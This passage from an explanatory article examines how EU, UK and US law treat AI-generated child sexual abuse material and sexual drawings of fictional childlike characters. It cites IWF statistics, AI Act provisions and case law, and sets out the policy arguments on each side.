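The other covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It takes its definition of this material from Article 2 of Directive 2011/93/EU (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That definition includes material showing a child, or a person who appears to be one, in sexually explicit conduct, and "realistic images" of a child. The word "realistic" suggests that the ban does not cover ordinary anime drawings. But the directive doesn't explicitly exclude drawings, and a court could read "any material that visually depicts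 a child" more broadly.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, a provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the system's design or training makes that result foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Being able to produce the material therefore does not by itself make a model illegal, but a developer who trains on both images of children and adult sexual content could find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

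National laws still vary. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026) reported that EU negotiators agreed in June 2026 on a new directive that would make possession of AI-generated abuse material a crime throughout the bloc. The agreement still needed formal adoption at that point.

Clothed sexual poses often fall outside the rules on drawings, because those rules mainly cover sexual acts and genitals. The law on images of real children sometimes covers clothed poses too. In *United States v. Knox* (1994), a federal appeals court held that videos focusing on clothed girls' genital areas could be child pornography.

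### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The IWF, a UK-based organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, counts realistic AI images separately from drawings. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Another 82 items were non-photographic, a category that includes cartoons and illustrations.

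IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic and 81 non-photographic still images, so drawings and other non-photographic images made up less than 2% of the illegal AI stills. About 64% of the realistic images were in the least severe legal category, which the IWF describes as nude or partly nude children in sexual poses.

In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. According to bdnews24, it found 6,310, compared with about 4,500 the year before. The 2025 figure matches the count of realistic images, so the 2026 figure probably excludes drawings too.

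Anime generators may be misused more often than the small number of drawings suggests. The IWF counts a drawing only if it meets a narrower legal test, which many clothed sexual poses would not. The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, as IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes when discussing videos. The figures don't measure how much drawn material exists on art sites or people's own computers.

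### The dispute over fictional drawings

People disagree about sexual drawings of fictional characters who look like children, when nobody would mistake the drawings for photographs, but few defend sexual fakes of real children.

Child-protection groups argue that AI images can have real victims even when the child pictured is imaginary. The IWF points out that people often make such material from real children's faces or bodies, either directly or through a model's training data. Someone whose abuse images are in that data may feel that every new image continues the abuse. This argument is strong for models trained on abuse images, but it doesn't apply to hand-made drawings or to models trained without such images.

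They also worry about the effect on viewers. The IWF says that AI abuse images can increase the risk that viewers will abuse children in person. Creţu and colleagues say such images may make people less sensitive to child exploitation, but the work they cite is a master's thesis. Neither source provides evidence specific to anime. Another common argument, that fake images waste the time of investigators looking for real children, applies mainly to images that look real.

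Defenders of free expression argue first that an image of a fictional character has no victim. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court reasoned that an image made without a real child does not record a crime, and that the chance it might encourage one is not enough to justify a ban. The Court also noted that teenage sexuality has long been a subject of serious art, including *Romeo and Juliet*. A broad ban could affect a comic about growing up or a survivor's account of abuse.

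The difficulty of judging age strengthens their case. If two reasonable people disagree about whether a character is 16 or 20, an artist can't be sure which drawings are legal and may avoid the subject. Courts can apply the UK's predominant-impression test, but the artist still has to predict their decision. Supporters of the British approach can reply that section 62 limits this problem by applying only to pornographic images of an extreme kind.

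Image generators complicate the free-expression argument, because a model can produce more than the drawing being defended. Creţu and colleagues included artworks in their definition of child pictures partly because a model might combine a child's shape learned from a sculpture with the texture of real skin. A model that can draw sexual images of childlike anime characters might produce realistic ones after further training. Someone could therefore defend an artist's right to make a fictional drawing and still support restrictions on releasing such a model.
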